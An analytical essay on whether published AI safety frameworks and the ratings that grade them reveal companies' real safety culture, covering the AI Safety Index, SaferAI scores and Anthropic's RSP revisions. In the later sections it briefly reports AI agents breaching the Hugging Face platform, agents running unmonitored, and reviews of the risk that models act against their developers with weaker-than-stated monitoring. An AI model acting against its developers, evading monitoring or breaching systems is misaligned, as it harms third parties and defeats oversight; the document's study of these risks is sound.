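# Do published AI safety policies reveal safety culture? The skeptics' case against document-based ratings

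## How the ratings are made and what their authors claim for them

Since 2023, a dozen AI developers have published policies on how they will handle catastrophic risks from their models. Several outside groups grade these policies, often together with other material the companies release. Major newspapers report the results, and a reader could easily take a C+ or a 34% as a measure of how seriously a company treats safety. Skeptics doubt that published material can show this, which depends on how people inside the company behave when safety conflicts with something else they want.

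### Safety frameworks and safety culture

A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will identify, assess and limit catastrophic risks from its AI models. In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) find that a typical framework has four parts. First, the company explains how a model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as by helping someone build a biological weapon or by escaping human control. Second, it describes how it will test for the relevant abilities and which results would count as a warning. Third, it lists the safeguards it will have in place for each level of ability, often with a "red line" at which work must stop until the model can be made safe. Fourth, it describes its governance, including who makes decisions, who checks them, and who outside the company is told the results.

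METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* credits the idea to METR itself, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since followed, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

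Safety culture is the set of shared habits and priorities that determine how people in an organisation treat risk, above all when safety takes extra time or money. An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the term in a 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident, and it spread before anyone had settled what it meant. The group's fourth report, INSAG-4, published as IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), defined it as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, which ensure that plant safety gets the attention it deserves "as an overriding priority". Other industries have their own definitions. RSSB's *What is safety culture?*, a guide from Britain's rail safety body, lists several, including "the way we do things around here", and no definition is generally accepted.

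The nuclear group wanted people to be able to judge the culture of a particular plant, but attitudes are invisible. Raters of AI companies now have the same problem. The group looked for "tangible manifestations" that people could use to test the underlying attitudes. A written policy is one of these. The group called it the primary indication of commitment at the top of an organisation, and wanted it to include a statement that safety may override production.

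The policy was only where an assessment began, however. An assessor could also ask staff at various levels, for example, whether they follow procedures strictly even when a quicker method is available. More evidence came from audits, plant inspections and the operating record, including unplanned shutdowns, radiation exposures and significant events. Hospitals and railways now commonly use staff surveys to ask a whole workforce similar questions. The IAEA group expected every organisation to say "But this is what we do already" when given a description of good safety culture. It warned that good practices are not enough if people carry them out mechanically.

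The groups that grade AI companies have no right to inspect the premises or question the engineers, so they work mostly from documents. The dispute is over whether a good framework, or a good public record more generally, is reliable evidence of a good safety culture.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from new technologies, publishes the broadest of the current ratings. The fourth edition of its *AI Safety Index*, released in July 2026, gives letter grades to nine companies.

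The institute's staff first choose 37 indicators, such as whether a company lets outside experts test a model before release. The indicators cover six domains: risk assessment (6 indicators), current harms (9), safety frameworks (4), existential safety (4), governance and accountability (4) and information sharing (10). Existential safety here means a company's preparations for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. The staff then pick the companies, mainly by their place on a public leaderboard of model performance and their continued investment in frontier systems, and include at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia.

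The institute compiles a file of evidence on each company, mostly from the company's own policies, research papers, blog posts, and the system cards that describe a new model's abilities and limits. Press reports and outside researchers' test results fill some of the gaps. The institute also emailed the companies a survey of 35 questions on matters they seldom disclose, such as their whistleblowing rules and their ties to outside testers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered it, but Elon Musk's xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral did not. The evidence covers the period up to June 3, 2026.

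Seven outside experts in machine learning and AI governance read the files and give each company a letter grade in the domains that match their expertise. The grading sheets describe the letters in absolute terms. In the current harms domain, for instance, an A requires no meaningful safety failures, and an F means widespread failures with minimal or ineffective safeguards. No formula sets the weight of each indicator within a domain, so one reviewer may give the most weight to outside testing and another to the quality of a company's internal tests.

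The institute converts the letters to numbers on the American scale, where an A is 4.0 and a B is 3.0, and averages the reviewers' grades in each domain. It then averages the six domains, so information sharing counts as much as current harms. The individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the reviewers disagreed.

The highest grade was a C+, which Anthropic received with a score of 2.66. OpenAI scored 2.28 and received a C, just below the 2.3 that corresponds to a C+. Three companies failed, including xAI, whose 0.65 was just below the 0.7 that corresponds to a D-.

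### SaferAI's percentages

SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit, grades only a company's safety framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. An earlier version of the rating covered all the documents a company had published. The team dropped that approach partly because some companies publish far more than others, and partly because a research paper may describe something a company did once, while a framework is a formal commitment to keep doing it.

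The criteria fall into four groups of equal weight: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the whole process. Each criterion has a checklist. One criterion, for example, requires the company to state the most harm it will accept in each area of risk, such as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage. A scorer compares the framework with the checklist and picks one of seven marks. A 0% means the company does not mention the subject, 25% that it gives sparse detail, 50% that it has a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% that it meets the highest possible standard. The researchers weight the criteria within each group by how important they judge them to be. Anthropic's results for the four groups were 26%, 21%, 41% and 49%, which average to its overall 34%.

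Phrasing greatly affects the scores. "We will" earns more than "we may consider" because the team reasons that a framework should let outsiders examine a company's plans before a danger arrives, and a statement of what the company might do tells them very little. Two researchers did the first scoring and two more checked it for consistency. The team published its quotations and reasoning for all 780 scores, so readers can see exactly where they disagree.

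Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere, a Canadian developer, to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. These would be very low as school marks, but the researchers describe their benchmark, which reflects what older industries took decades to build, as aspirational.

A few of the criteria concern culture itself, and SaferAI scores these from the text as well. The chipmaker NVIDIA received 75% for risk culture because its framework describes building awareness of risk into engineers' daily work, interviewing engineering teams and holding regular safety drills. Anthropic received 90% for "speak-up culture" because it promises an anonymous reporting channel and protection from retaliation. A nuclear assessor would welcome such passages but would also ask the engineers about the drills.

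The scores are also a little old. Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2 of its RSP, from May 2025. Version 3, from February 2026, dropped the company's promise to pause unilaterally if required safeguards were not ready. The Index reviewers worked from version 3.2, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on July 8. The Future of Life Institute notes that SaferAI updated its own ranking that month, so the percentages here are best read as an earlier baseline.

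### How the choice of evidence changes the ranking

Zach Stein-Perlman built a third rating, AI Lab Watch, as a personal project and stopped maintaining it in September 2025. He listed things AI companies could do to improve safety and collected public information on whether they were doing them. He weighted each item by its importance and by how much it reveals about a company. The evidence went beyond frameworks to include safety research and the reports that accompany new models.

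AI Lab Watch and SaferAI differ sharply on how Meta compares with Google DeepMind. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while SaferAI gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 21%. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework contains firmer commitments on modelling how harms could come about and on monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind's relies on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". A rating based only on the framework gives Google DeepMind no credit for its other safety work.

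A one-point lead means little, because it would have disappeared if the scorers had moved about three criteria of average weight by one 25-point step each. It is more striking that a fourfold difference on one rating disappears on the other. The table compares SaferAI's scores with the Index's scorecard.

| Company | Index grade | Index score | Index grade for safety frameworks only | SaferAI score |
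|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | 34% |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | 20% |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | 21% |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | not rated |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | not rated |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | 16% |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | not rated |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | not rated |

Meta's position in the Index depends heavily on which domains are counted. It is one step below Google DeepMind on frameworks alone, but well behind across all six domains. For the frameworks domain, the institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence but had its own panel do the grading, and the panel still put Google DeepMind ahead. Both companies had revised their frameworks by then, so the difference may be due as much to the documents as to the judges.

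Percentages from different ratings are not comparable. Wang, Huang and colleagues scored sixteen companies on whether their disclosed behaviour matched the companies' 2023 voluntary commitments to the White House. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and the average was 54%. SaferAI gives OpenAI 33% because matching a nuclear operator's risk management is much harder than meeting the eight White House commitments.

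Still, Anthropic and OpenAI hold the top two places in both columns of the table, and xAI does badly in both. The ratings are more consistent for the companies at the top and bottom than for those in the middle.

### The case for grading documents

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge in their paper that a framework is not the same as practice. They argue that frameworks are still worth grading, partly because once one developer has publicly promised something, its rivals find it harder to call the idea impractical. Anthropic, for example, has a Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive who oversees its framework, while nine of the twelve companies scored zero for having such a post. A company that copied the best published provision on every criterion would score 51%, nearly three times the median.

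Public grades may also put pressure on companies that want to look responsible. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung hope for a "race to the top", in which a poor grade or the wish to be the best leads a company to improve its framework. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence had the same hope in 2023, when it scored companies against 42 practices recommended by the British government. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies respond to public assessment, particularly where their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. Detailed scoring also shows a company what to fix, and SaferAI attaches a suggested improvement to each of its 780 marks.

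The legal argument is probably the strongest, because the text of a framework matters in law whatever the culture behind it. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, although it remains unclear what would count as a violation. In the European Union, companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice that requires them to submit a framework to regulators. Regulators can do little with a promise to act "as appropriate", so someone has to read these documents closely and point out where they commit the company to nothing. Officials who will have to judge frameworks later can also learn from how others judge them now.

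Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung suggest three methods for grading a framework: surveys of outside researchers, structured rounds in which experts grade, discuss and grade again, and audits by a third party with access to confidential information and key staff. Such an audit would be much closer to what the nuclear industry does. The Index, SaferAI's rating and AI Lab Watch don't include one.

Stein-Perlman made the most modest case for his ratings. Announcing a new version of AI Lab Watch in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, he wrote that he did not feel great about the numbers and saw the site mainly as a collection of information. One reader asked why it then had so many numbers, and another asked what a score of 37% was supposed to mean. He replied that the numbers were "much better than nothing" and better than any substitute then available. One of the site's designers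 added that without them readers would face a huge amount of prose, with no sign of where the companies differed most.

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges the limits of its grades. Companies control what they disclose, so a reviewer often cannot tell whether a company does little or just discloses little. Reviewers cannot see some important practices at all, such as how much a company spends on protecting its models from theft. The institute cannot check individual claims independently and has to assume that official reports are truthful, which it calls a significant limitation given the stakes. It also concedes that by concentrating on practices it can observe and document, it may undervalue things that are crucial but hard to measure, such as safety culture.

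## The objection that documents do not show what companies do

A company describes its intentions in its framework, but its safety culture shows mainly when those intentions are hard to follow, for example when a worrying test result arrives a week before a launch and a rival has just released something better. Suppose two companies publish identical frameworks, but in that situation one would delay the launch and the other would find a reason to reinterpret the test. A rating based on the text would be the same for both. Their behaviour would also look the same for most of the year, because a company needs little commitment to follow a rule that requires no sacrifice.

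A company's policies can overstate its safety practices without anyone lying, because managers may mean a promise when they write it and learn only later how hard it is to keep. Document-based ratings can also be too low, since a company with careful engineers but little documentation would score badly.

### Scoring culture from the text

The problem is clearest in SaferAI's rating, because three of its criteria are meant to score culture itself from the framework. "Tone from the top" covers whether leaders commit to managing risk, "risk culture" covers whether staff attend to risk in their daily work, and "speak-up culture" covers whether employees can safely report problems. Stelling and colleagues gave xAI 50%, 50% and 75% on these criteria, and Anthropic 50%, 50% and 90%. OpenAI got 25% for speak-up culture and no more than 10% for risk culture.

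The passages behind these marks are slight. xAI earned 50% for tone by writing that it seriously considers safety and security and warning that people could lose control of advanced AI. It earned 50% for risk culture by saying it may survey employees about future developments in AI. Anthropic earned the same mark for risk culture with compulsory training in information security. For speak-up culture, xAI promised to protect whistleblowers, including those who warn government agencies of imminent threats to the public. OpenAI's framework mentioned a whistleblowing policy but included no promise not to retaliate.

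The AI Safety Index panel used wider evidence in July 2026 and came to a very different view. It gave Anthropic a B, OpenAI a C and xAI an F for governance and accountability. Three of the four indicators in that domain concern whistleblowing, and the Future of Life Institute found that only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. On SaferAI's criterion, OpenAI has a third of xAI's mark even though OpenAI has published a whistleblowing policy and xAI has not.

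The comparison is imperfect. SaferAI scored a framework that xAI released in August 2025, while the Index evidence runs to June 2026. In December 2025, much closer to SaferAI's assessment, the Index panel had given xAI a D. The Index domain also covers a company's legal structure, which has little to do with whether employees speak up. xAI had answered the institute's survey before but did not in 2026, so the F may partly reflect the missing response. The institute says that a lack of evidence largely determined its assessment of the lower-ranked companies.

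xAI did well on SaferAI's culture criteria, where a sentence or two stating good intentions can earn half marks, but it scored 16% across all the governance criteria, against 49% for Anthropic. Most of the governance criteria require something specific, such as a risk committee, an internal audit or a named executive, and xAI described few of these. Frameworks therefore seem least informative on the criteria closest to safety culture.

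xAI departed from its published framework in at least one case. It had committed in the framework to sharing its models' test results, but in July 2025 it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that reports them. The following month it published a final version of the framework without the draft's specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 had exceeded on tests of cyberattack skills. xAI also changed "would" to "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to let outside teams test its safeguards. Stelling and colleagues lowered several of xAI's marks for the weaker wording, but they could not lower them for the missing model card because they do not score conduct.

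### Anthropic's withdrawn promise

Anthropic, which ranks first in both the Index and SaferAI's rating, is a more useful example for critics of the ratings. In the first version of its RSP, in 2023, the company committed to pause training or delay the release of more powerful models whenever its safety measures fell behind. A later version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to regulate. Version 3, in February 2026, removed the unilateral promise to pause or delay.

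Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter about AI, argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had broken promises that people had relied on. He collected examples of how the company's staff used to describe the policy. When a critic complained that the conditions for a pause were unclear, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger replied that they were very clear and that the critic could not have read the document. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, said that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had benefited from this impression and that "only statements of intent" remain. He promised to publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever makes a long and costly pause.

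Mowshowitz nevertheless wrote that the old commitments had been very good for safety and for the spread of similar policies, because Anthropic had treated breaking them as a serious matter. He was sorry to lose them, and he thanked the company for announcing the change openly instead of quietly breaking its word later. His complaint is about companies' promises, not scorecards, but it also applies to ratings that give credit for those promises.

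Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy at Anthropic, published a personal defence of the new version on the day of the change. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had said it might do so if rivals did not adopt similar rules. He conceded that readers could easily have thought the company had made a binding commitment to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. He also argued that the strictest requirements had begun to distort the company's risk assessments.

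Karnofsky's account contains some of the best evidence that a framework can change behaviour. Anthropic wanted to stop users from tricking its models into helping with chemical or biological weapons, which required work from many teams with other priorities, including those responsible for its products and customers. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have achieved the same level of protection without something like the RSP, which made the goal public and gave an executive the job of pursuing it. He thinks the policy worked because missing a declared target would be embarrassing, and that this did not require an unbreakable promise. He has an obvious interest in the policy's reputation, but he describes a plausible way for a written policy to affect what engineers do.

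Karnofsky is much less encouraging about promises to pause. He does not believe any leading AI company will unilaterally stop or significantly slow its work because of such a policy. If a company made the promise only to look good, he expects it to drop the promise once keeping it harms the company. Raters look for pause commitments in frameworks, but if he is right, they can infer little from one about what the company would do.

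A document can also lag behind the thinking inside a company. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, recalled in comments reproduced by Mowshowitz that staff could read early discussion of something like version 3 by January 2025. SaferAI scored version 2.2, which Anthropic published that May. To explain the score for tone from the top, Stelling and colleagues quoted Anthropic's description of the RSP as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic withdrew that commitment nine months after publishing version 2.2. The scorers had read the text correctly, but they could not have learned from it that the company was already discussing a replacement.

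### A better grade after the retreat

The Index reviewers knew about the change and disliked it. One wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the Future of Life Institute recommended that the company reverse it. Yet Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose from a C+ in December 2025 to a B- in July 2026. Its overall score barely changed, from 2.67 to 2.66.

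There are innocent explanations. With version 3, Anthropic introduced regular risk reports, which cover models it uses only internally, and moved toward letting outsiders review them. The panel gave it credit for external reviews and for third-party checks that it follows its own procedures. In May 2026, METR published one such review, on the part of Anthropic's February report about AI systems automating research. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion and expected Anthropic to amend the public version. Outside criticism that leads to a correction may well be more valuable than a promise to pause that the company was not going to keep.

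Two of the eight December reviewers had also left the panel, and one new reviewer had joined. Reviewers grade only some of the domains, so the group that graded frameworks may have changed by more than that. The grade rose by a single step, which one or two different reviewers could produce.

But the domain's design also matters, because none of its four indicators specifically measures whether a company kept to its previous framework. Reviewers can take broken promises into account. Google DeepMind, which they also accused of abandoning its pause commitments, fell from a C+ to a C. A company can still withdraw its most demanding promise, improve the rest of the document and receive a higher grade.

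### Evidence from inside Anthropic and OpenAI

A better test of the objection is to compare what the public can read with what people with more access see. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) came close to doing this for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They read the internal version of the report that Anthropic published in August 2026. The section they reviewed covers the risk that the company's models will act against their developers' wishes when the stakes are high.

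Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of the company's safeguards or training methods. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think that the company monitored its models less well than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public report would therefore have thought too highly of a safeguard at the top-rated company.

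It was a fairly light review. Jurkovic and colleagues also relied on a document, since they worked only from the internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication, although it made no redactions. METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. It saw a private version of the same August report and extensive unpublished data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Neither review measured culture, but both found the situation inside Anthropic somewhat worse than the company had presented it.

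A document can reveal a good deal about practice when a company uses it to report events. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, admitted that he had been wrong to doubt the value of these reports, because Anthropic had disclosed alarming things that it could have left out. In one case, AI agents with access to sensitive resources ran without restrictions or monitoring. A commentary on a personal blog, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes another disclosure, an eleven-month gap in an automated filter that the company had not noticed earlier. Such disclosures are hard to score because the lapses count against Anthropic while its candour counts in its favour, and a rival that publishes no such report may have had the same lapses.

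The most pointed criticism at OpenAI came from David Robinson, who worked there for three and a half years and wrote the safety reports for twelve launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He resigned and explained why in an essay in The Atlantic on October 3, 2026. He wrote that the company's sprint from one launch to the next left too little room for care, and he called for the rigour of a nuclear plant. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that OpenAI works by trial and error, which "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures are growing as the systems become more capable. He gave the example of OpenAI's own agents breaching the AI platform Hugging Face. He repeated to NPR that the "culture is broken", as Simon (2026) reported in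 *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*. OpenAI answered that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

Reports like Robinson's are a large part of the evidence for the Index. In July, OpenAI led the risk assessment domain because of its broad range of tests and its work with outside testers. A company can test widely and still move too fast, so Robinson's criticism is consistent with that ranking. But it suggests that a reader could study the test results closely and learn little about the pressure on the people who produced them. Robinson is only one former employee, though, and without a staff survey nobody outside the company knows how many of his colleagues agree.

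Robinson resigned after the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers over an alleged leak. Bot Mutiny describes the allegation as mishandling sensitive information and notes that TechCrunch reported no connection between the dismissals and Robinson's resignation.

An allegation like this is hard to interpret from outside. If OpenAI dismissed the three for raising safety concerns, SaferAI's score of 25% for the company's speak-up culture seems more justified than it did beside xAI's 75%, because Stelling and colleagues had marked OpenAI down for not promising to refrain from retaliation. If the three mishandled sensitive information, the episode reveals much less about the company's culture.

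### How the raters answer

SaferAI accepts most of the objection. Stelling and colleagues write that they may underrate a company with strong internal practices and sparse documents, and overrate one with detailed commitments and poor follow-through. They add that outsiders cannot tell these cases apart without independent audits. They also score whether a company describes a process, not whether the process is good, so a company could earn marks for promising an outside audit even if it then hired a weak auditor.

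Some promises may be easy to make. On 24 of the 65 criteria, the best score went to a company outside the five leading developers. The researchers suggest that the leaders could learn from these companies, but they also offer a less flattering explanation, that companies further from the frontier face less pressure to carry out what they promise.

The raters argue that a weak framework is itself a failing. They chose practices that they think companies ought to document publicly, so a low score probably means that the framework, taken at face value, describes inadequate risk management. This is a good argument about accountability, because outsiders cannot hold a company to a rule it has not published. It is a weaker argument about culture. A company with excellent habits and a thin framework deserves criticism for the framework, but its low score does not show that its engineers are careless.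 A high score is even harder to interpret, because it shows that the commitments exist but not whether anyone would honour them.

The Future of Life Institute responds to this objection by grading conduct as well as documents. In the July edition it calls stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice", though it is describing the gap between what leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI say in public and how their companies behave commercially and politically. One of the 37 indicators covers reporting culture and whistleblowing track record, for which reviewers consider how leaders behave, past incidents and third-party evidence.

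The panel found conduct that a scorer reading only the policies would have missed. Meta's whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well for quality, but the panel marked the company down because it had actively enforced a non-disparagement agreement, a contract in which someone promises not to criticise the company, and had suppressed dissent in other ways. Meta received a D+ for governance. The panel also found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba did not match their policies.

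Evidence about conduct is also biased, because it depends on what employees, journalists and courts reveal. A company that silenced its critics would have a clean record. The reviewers had this problem with DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Some found little to evaluate. Others noted that nobody had reported retaliation at these companies, which could mean that employees speak freely or that outsiders never hear from those who try.

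## The objection that scoring documents rewards good drafting

Grading a document can change how companies write the next one. Once they know that journalists, recruits and regulators look at their scores, they have a reason to write frameworks that score well, so a good score becomes weaker evidence of anything other than good drafting.

This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its value once people aim at it. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about British monetary policy, that statistical patterns tended to break down when the authorities tried to use them for control. Grading safety frameworks could similarly weaken the link between how detailed a framework is and how careful the company is. Before anyone gave out grades, a company that wrote a detailed framework probably employed people who had thought hard about the dangers, but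 a grade gives a less careful company a reason to write the same details.

Scoring documents might lead a company to write for the grader, or its staff to meet the letter of a commitment while neglecting its purpose. A company that is frank about its doubts might also score lower than one that hides them.

### Copying the best provisions

SaferAI's own calculation shows how far drafting alone could raise a score. Stelling and colleagues computed a "peer ceiling" by taking the best mark any of the twelve companies had earned on each of the 65 criteria and combining these marks with the usual weights.

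| Group of criteria | Median | Peer ceiling | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% | 31 points |
| Analysing risks | 17% | 28% | 11 points |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% | 33 points |
| Governing the process | 20% | 75% | 55 points |
| Overall | 18% | 51% | 33 points |

A median company could therefore rise from 18% to 51% by copying its rivals' best paragraphs, without changing how its engineers work. Copying only the governance provisions would raise it from about 18% to 32%, nearly level with OpenAI, assuming it had the median score in each of the four equally weighted groups of criteria. The governance criteria are also the closest to safety culture, because they cover who makes decisions, who can object and whether employees can report problems.

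Stelling and colleagues see the gap as room to improve. Banks and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and internal auditors, so AI companies could adopt them now, whereas good methods for analysing the risks of advanced AI may not exist yet. The researchers add that closing the gap could make companies substantially safer, assuming that better frameworks go with lower risk, which skeptics doubt.

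Some provisions are harder to copy than others. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, names the four officers who sit on its risk committee. A rival that copied the passage would have to set up a committee or publish something false. By contrast, a company can publish a promise about how it will respond to some future dangerous model without having to do anything at the time.

SaferAI's worry that companies outside the leading five may face less pressure to keep their promises applies here too, because those companies earned 24 of the 65 top marks that make up the ceiling. But they are seven of the twelve companies, so they would have earned about 38 if the marks had been spread evenly.

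G42, one of the seven, ranks third overall with 24%, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. It scored 90% for its risk committee and 90% for promising annual outside audits. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped to write G42's framework. That help may have produced a better policy, since SaferAI presumably bases its advice and its criteria on the same view of risk management. But a company that only wanted a high score would also benefit from the scorer's help, and readers couldn't tell the two cases apart from the score.

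These facts show that companies could game the rating, not that any company has done so. xAI and Google DeepMind both updated their frameworks during SaferAI's study, and both lost marks on several criteria. Google DeepMind removed two details that a company writing for SaferAI would have kept. It replaced the names of three internal councils with an "appropriate governance function", and it deleted a rough figure, a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace, from its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

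### Meeting the letter of a commitment

Goodhart's law can also operate inside a company, without any outside grader. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky describes this danger at Anthropic, which he calls "goodharting". He writes that people who have to implement a safety measure they think is unreasonable may work hard to satisfy its wording and lose sight of its purpose. He does not report a case of staff doing this deliberately, but he describes two ways he thinks the old RSP distorted the company's work.

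Anthropic's old policy would have required it to protect a model from state-backed hackers if it declared that the model had crossed one of the higher danger thresholds. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the protections ready in time without pausing development, possibly for years. In assessing risk, he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls as a result.

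The other was in security, where staff disagreed about what the policy's standard required. Some believed that even a technically skilled employee with authorised access should be unable to steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Others thought the standard did not cover such insiders. Much of the effort went into a few prominent measures, especially limits on how fast data can leave the company's systems. Karnofsky considers those limits a fairly good bet but worries that Anthropic neglected the many small, unglamorous improvements that protect against a wider range of attacks.

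His counterexample concerns chemical and biological weapons, where Anthropic had to block jailbreaks, the tricks users try to get a model to do something it should refuse. Largely because of pressure from the RSP, the company's researchers prioritized Constitutional Classifiers, filters that guard against dangerous uses of a model.

The filters were only part of the job. Engineers had to build them into the company's products and keep them cheap to run. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked, decided who should get an exemption, and made sure that partners offering the models on other platforms used the same filters. The Responsible Scaling Officer met regularly with people from many departments to keep the work on track.

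Anthropic then published a report on these safeguards. When staff later discussed changing the filters, someone would often point out that the company would have to explain the change in its next update. Karnofsky credits the RSP with the level of protection Anthropic reached, though he is unsure whether it was worth the energy that went into it.

Karnofsky thinks the difference was that the jailbreak goal was ambitious but achievable, while the later security goals were nowhere near achievable. SaferAI's criteria don't account for whether a goal is achievable. Stelling and colleagues marked Anthropic down for setting no security threshold at its next level of danger, where Karnofsky thought the company already could not meet people's expectations. A more precise promise would have earned a higher mark and, if he is right, added to the distortion.

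Karnofsky's account covers only one company and supports a change he had been pushing for about a year. But he helped METR develop the original idea of such policies, so he is partly describing flaws in his own design.

### The cost of candour

A company that doesn't know what it would do in an emergency might honestly write that it "may consider" a pause, and score lower than a company that wrote "we will pause" without meaning it. If Karnofsky is right that no leading developer would pause unilaterally for a significant period because of such a policy, the most truthful frameworks would lose marks on this point.

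Stelling and colleagues accept that flexible wording may suit a framework whose main purpose is to help a company learn, but they object to it when regulators and the public are supposed to hold the company to the text. They also recognise that an outside audit can provide accountability without firm public promises, and they give credit for such audits in some of their criteria.

The ratings also penalize hedging inconsistently. OpenAI earned 50% on the criterion for pausing development, the highest mark any company received, for committing to halt development at its most serious threshold. xAI also earned 50%, for writing that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". Stelling and colleagues call xAI's commitment heavily hedged. The hedging did not lower xAI's score relative to OpenAI's, but the rating also failed to distinguish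 two very different promises.

Graders could partly avoid this problem by paying more attention to what companies report after the fact. Karnofsky expects Anthropic's new risk reports to be more honest than its old assessments because an alarming conclusion no longer commits the company to a pause. He suggests that outsiders compare companies' reports as well as the policies that require them.

### Whether ratings change behaviour or only text

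Some distortion might be worth accepting if grades made companies behave better. The Foundation Model Transparency Index is one of the few ratings that have run long enough to test whether they do. It scores AI developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about matters such as their training data, computing power and the effects of their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025.

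The rise is good evidence that a rating can influence companies. For the second edition, the organisers no longer relied only on public information and asked developers to submit reports. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) records that developers released new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. Several revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used to train their main models, and some created internal procedures for preparing the reports.

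This is a favourable case for graders, though, because the index measures disclosure itself, so a company that publishes its energy use has become more transparent. But a company may add a paragraph about safety drills to its policy and never hold a drill.

The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because the averages are not strictly comparable. The researchers changed many of the indicators, scored some companies for the first time, and had to gather the information themselves for six of the thirteen companies. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, though it still finished in the top three.

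Wan and colleagues also found that companies scored much better when they put more effort into the process by preparing their own reports and engaging more with the researchers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon all finished in the middle, and the researchers suggest that major companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little incentive to earn a very high one. If safety ratings work the same way, they may embarrass the worst companies into improving without starting the "race to the top" that Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung hoped for.

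Whistleblowing policies are closer to safety culture, and two companies have published theirs. OpenAI did so in October 2024, after a damaging public row, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*. The first AI Safety Index came out that December, so it cannot have prompted OpenAI to publish.

Anthropic's case is less clear. In a survey response reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), the company said its policy was private but that it expected to share more soon. It published a policy on reporting breaches of its RSP that December, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025).

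The Index had criticised companies for keeping their whistleblowing policies private, and campaigners cited it in *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*. But California had just passed SB 53, which requires large developers to give staff an anonymous way to report catastrophic risks, and Anthropic had already committed in its RSP to establish such a policy. Any of these could have prompted the publication. Google DeepMind and xAI faced the same criticism and did not publish their policies.

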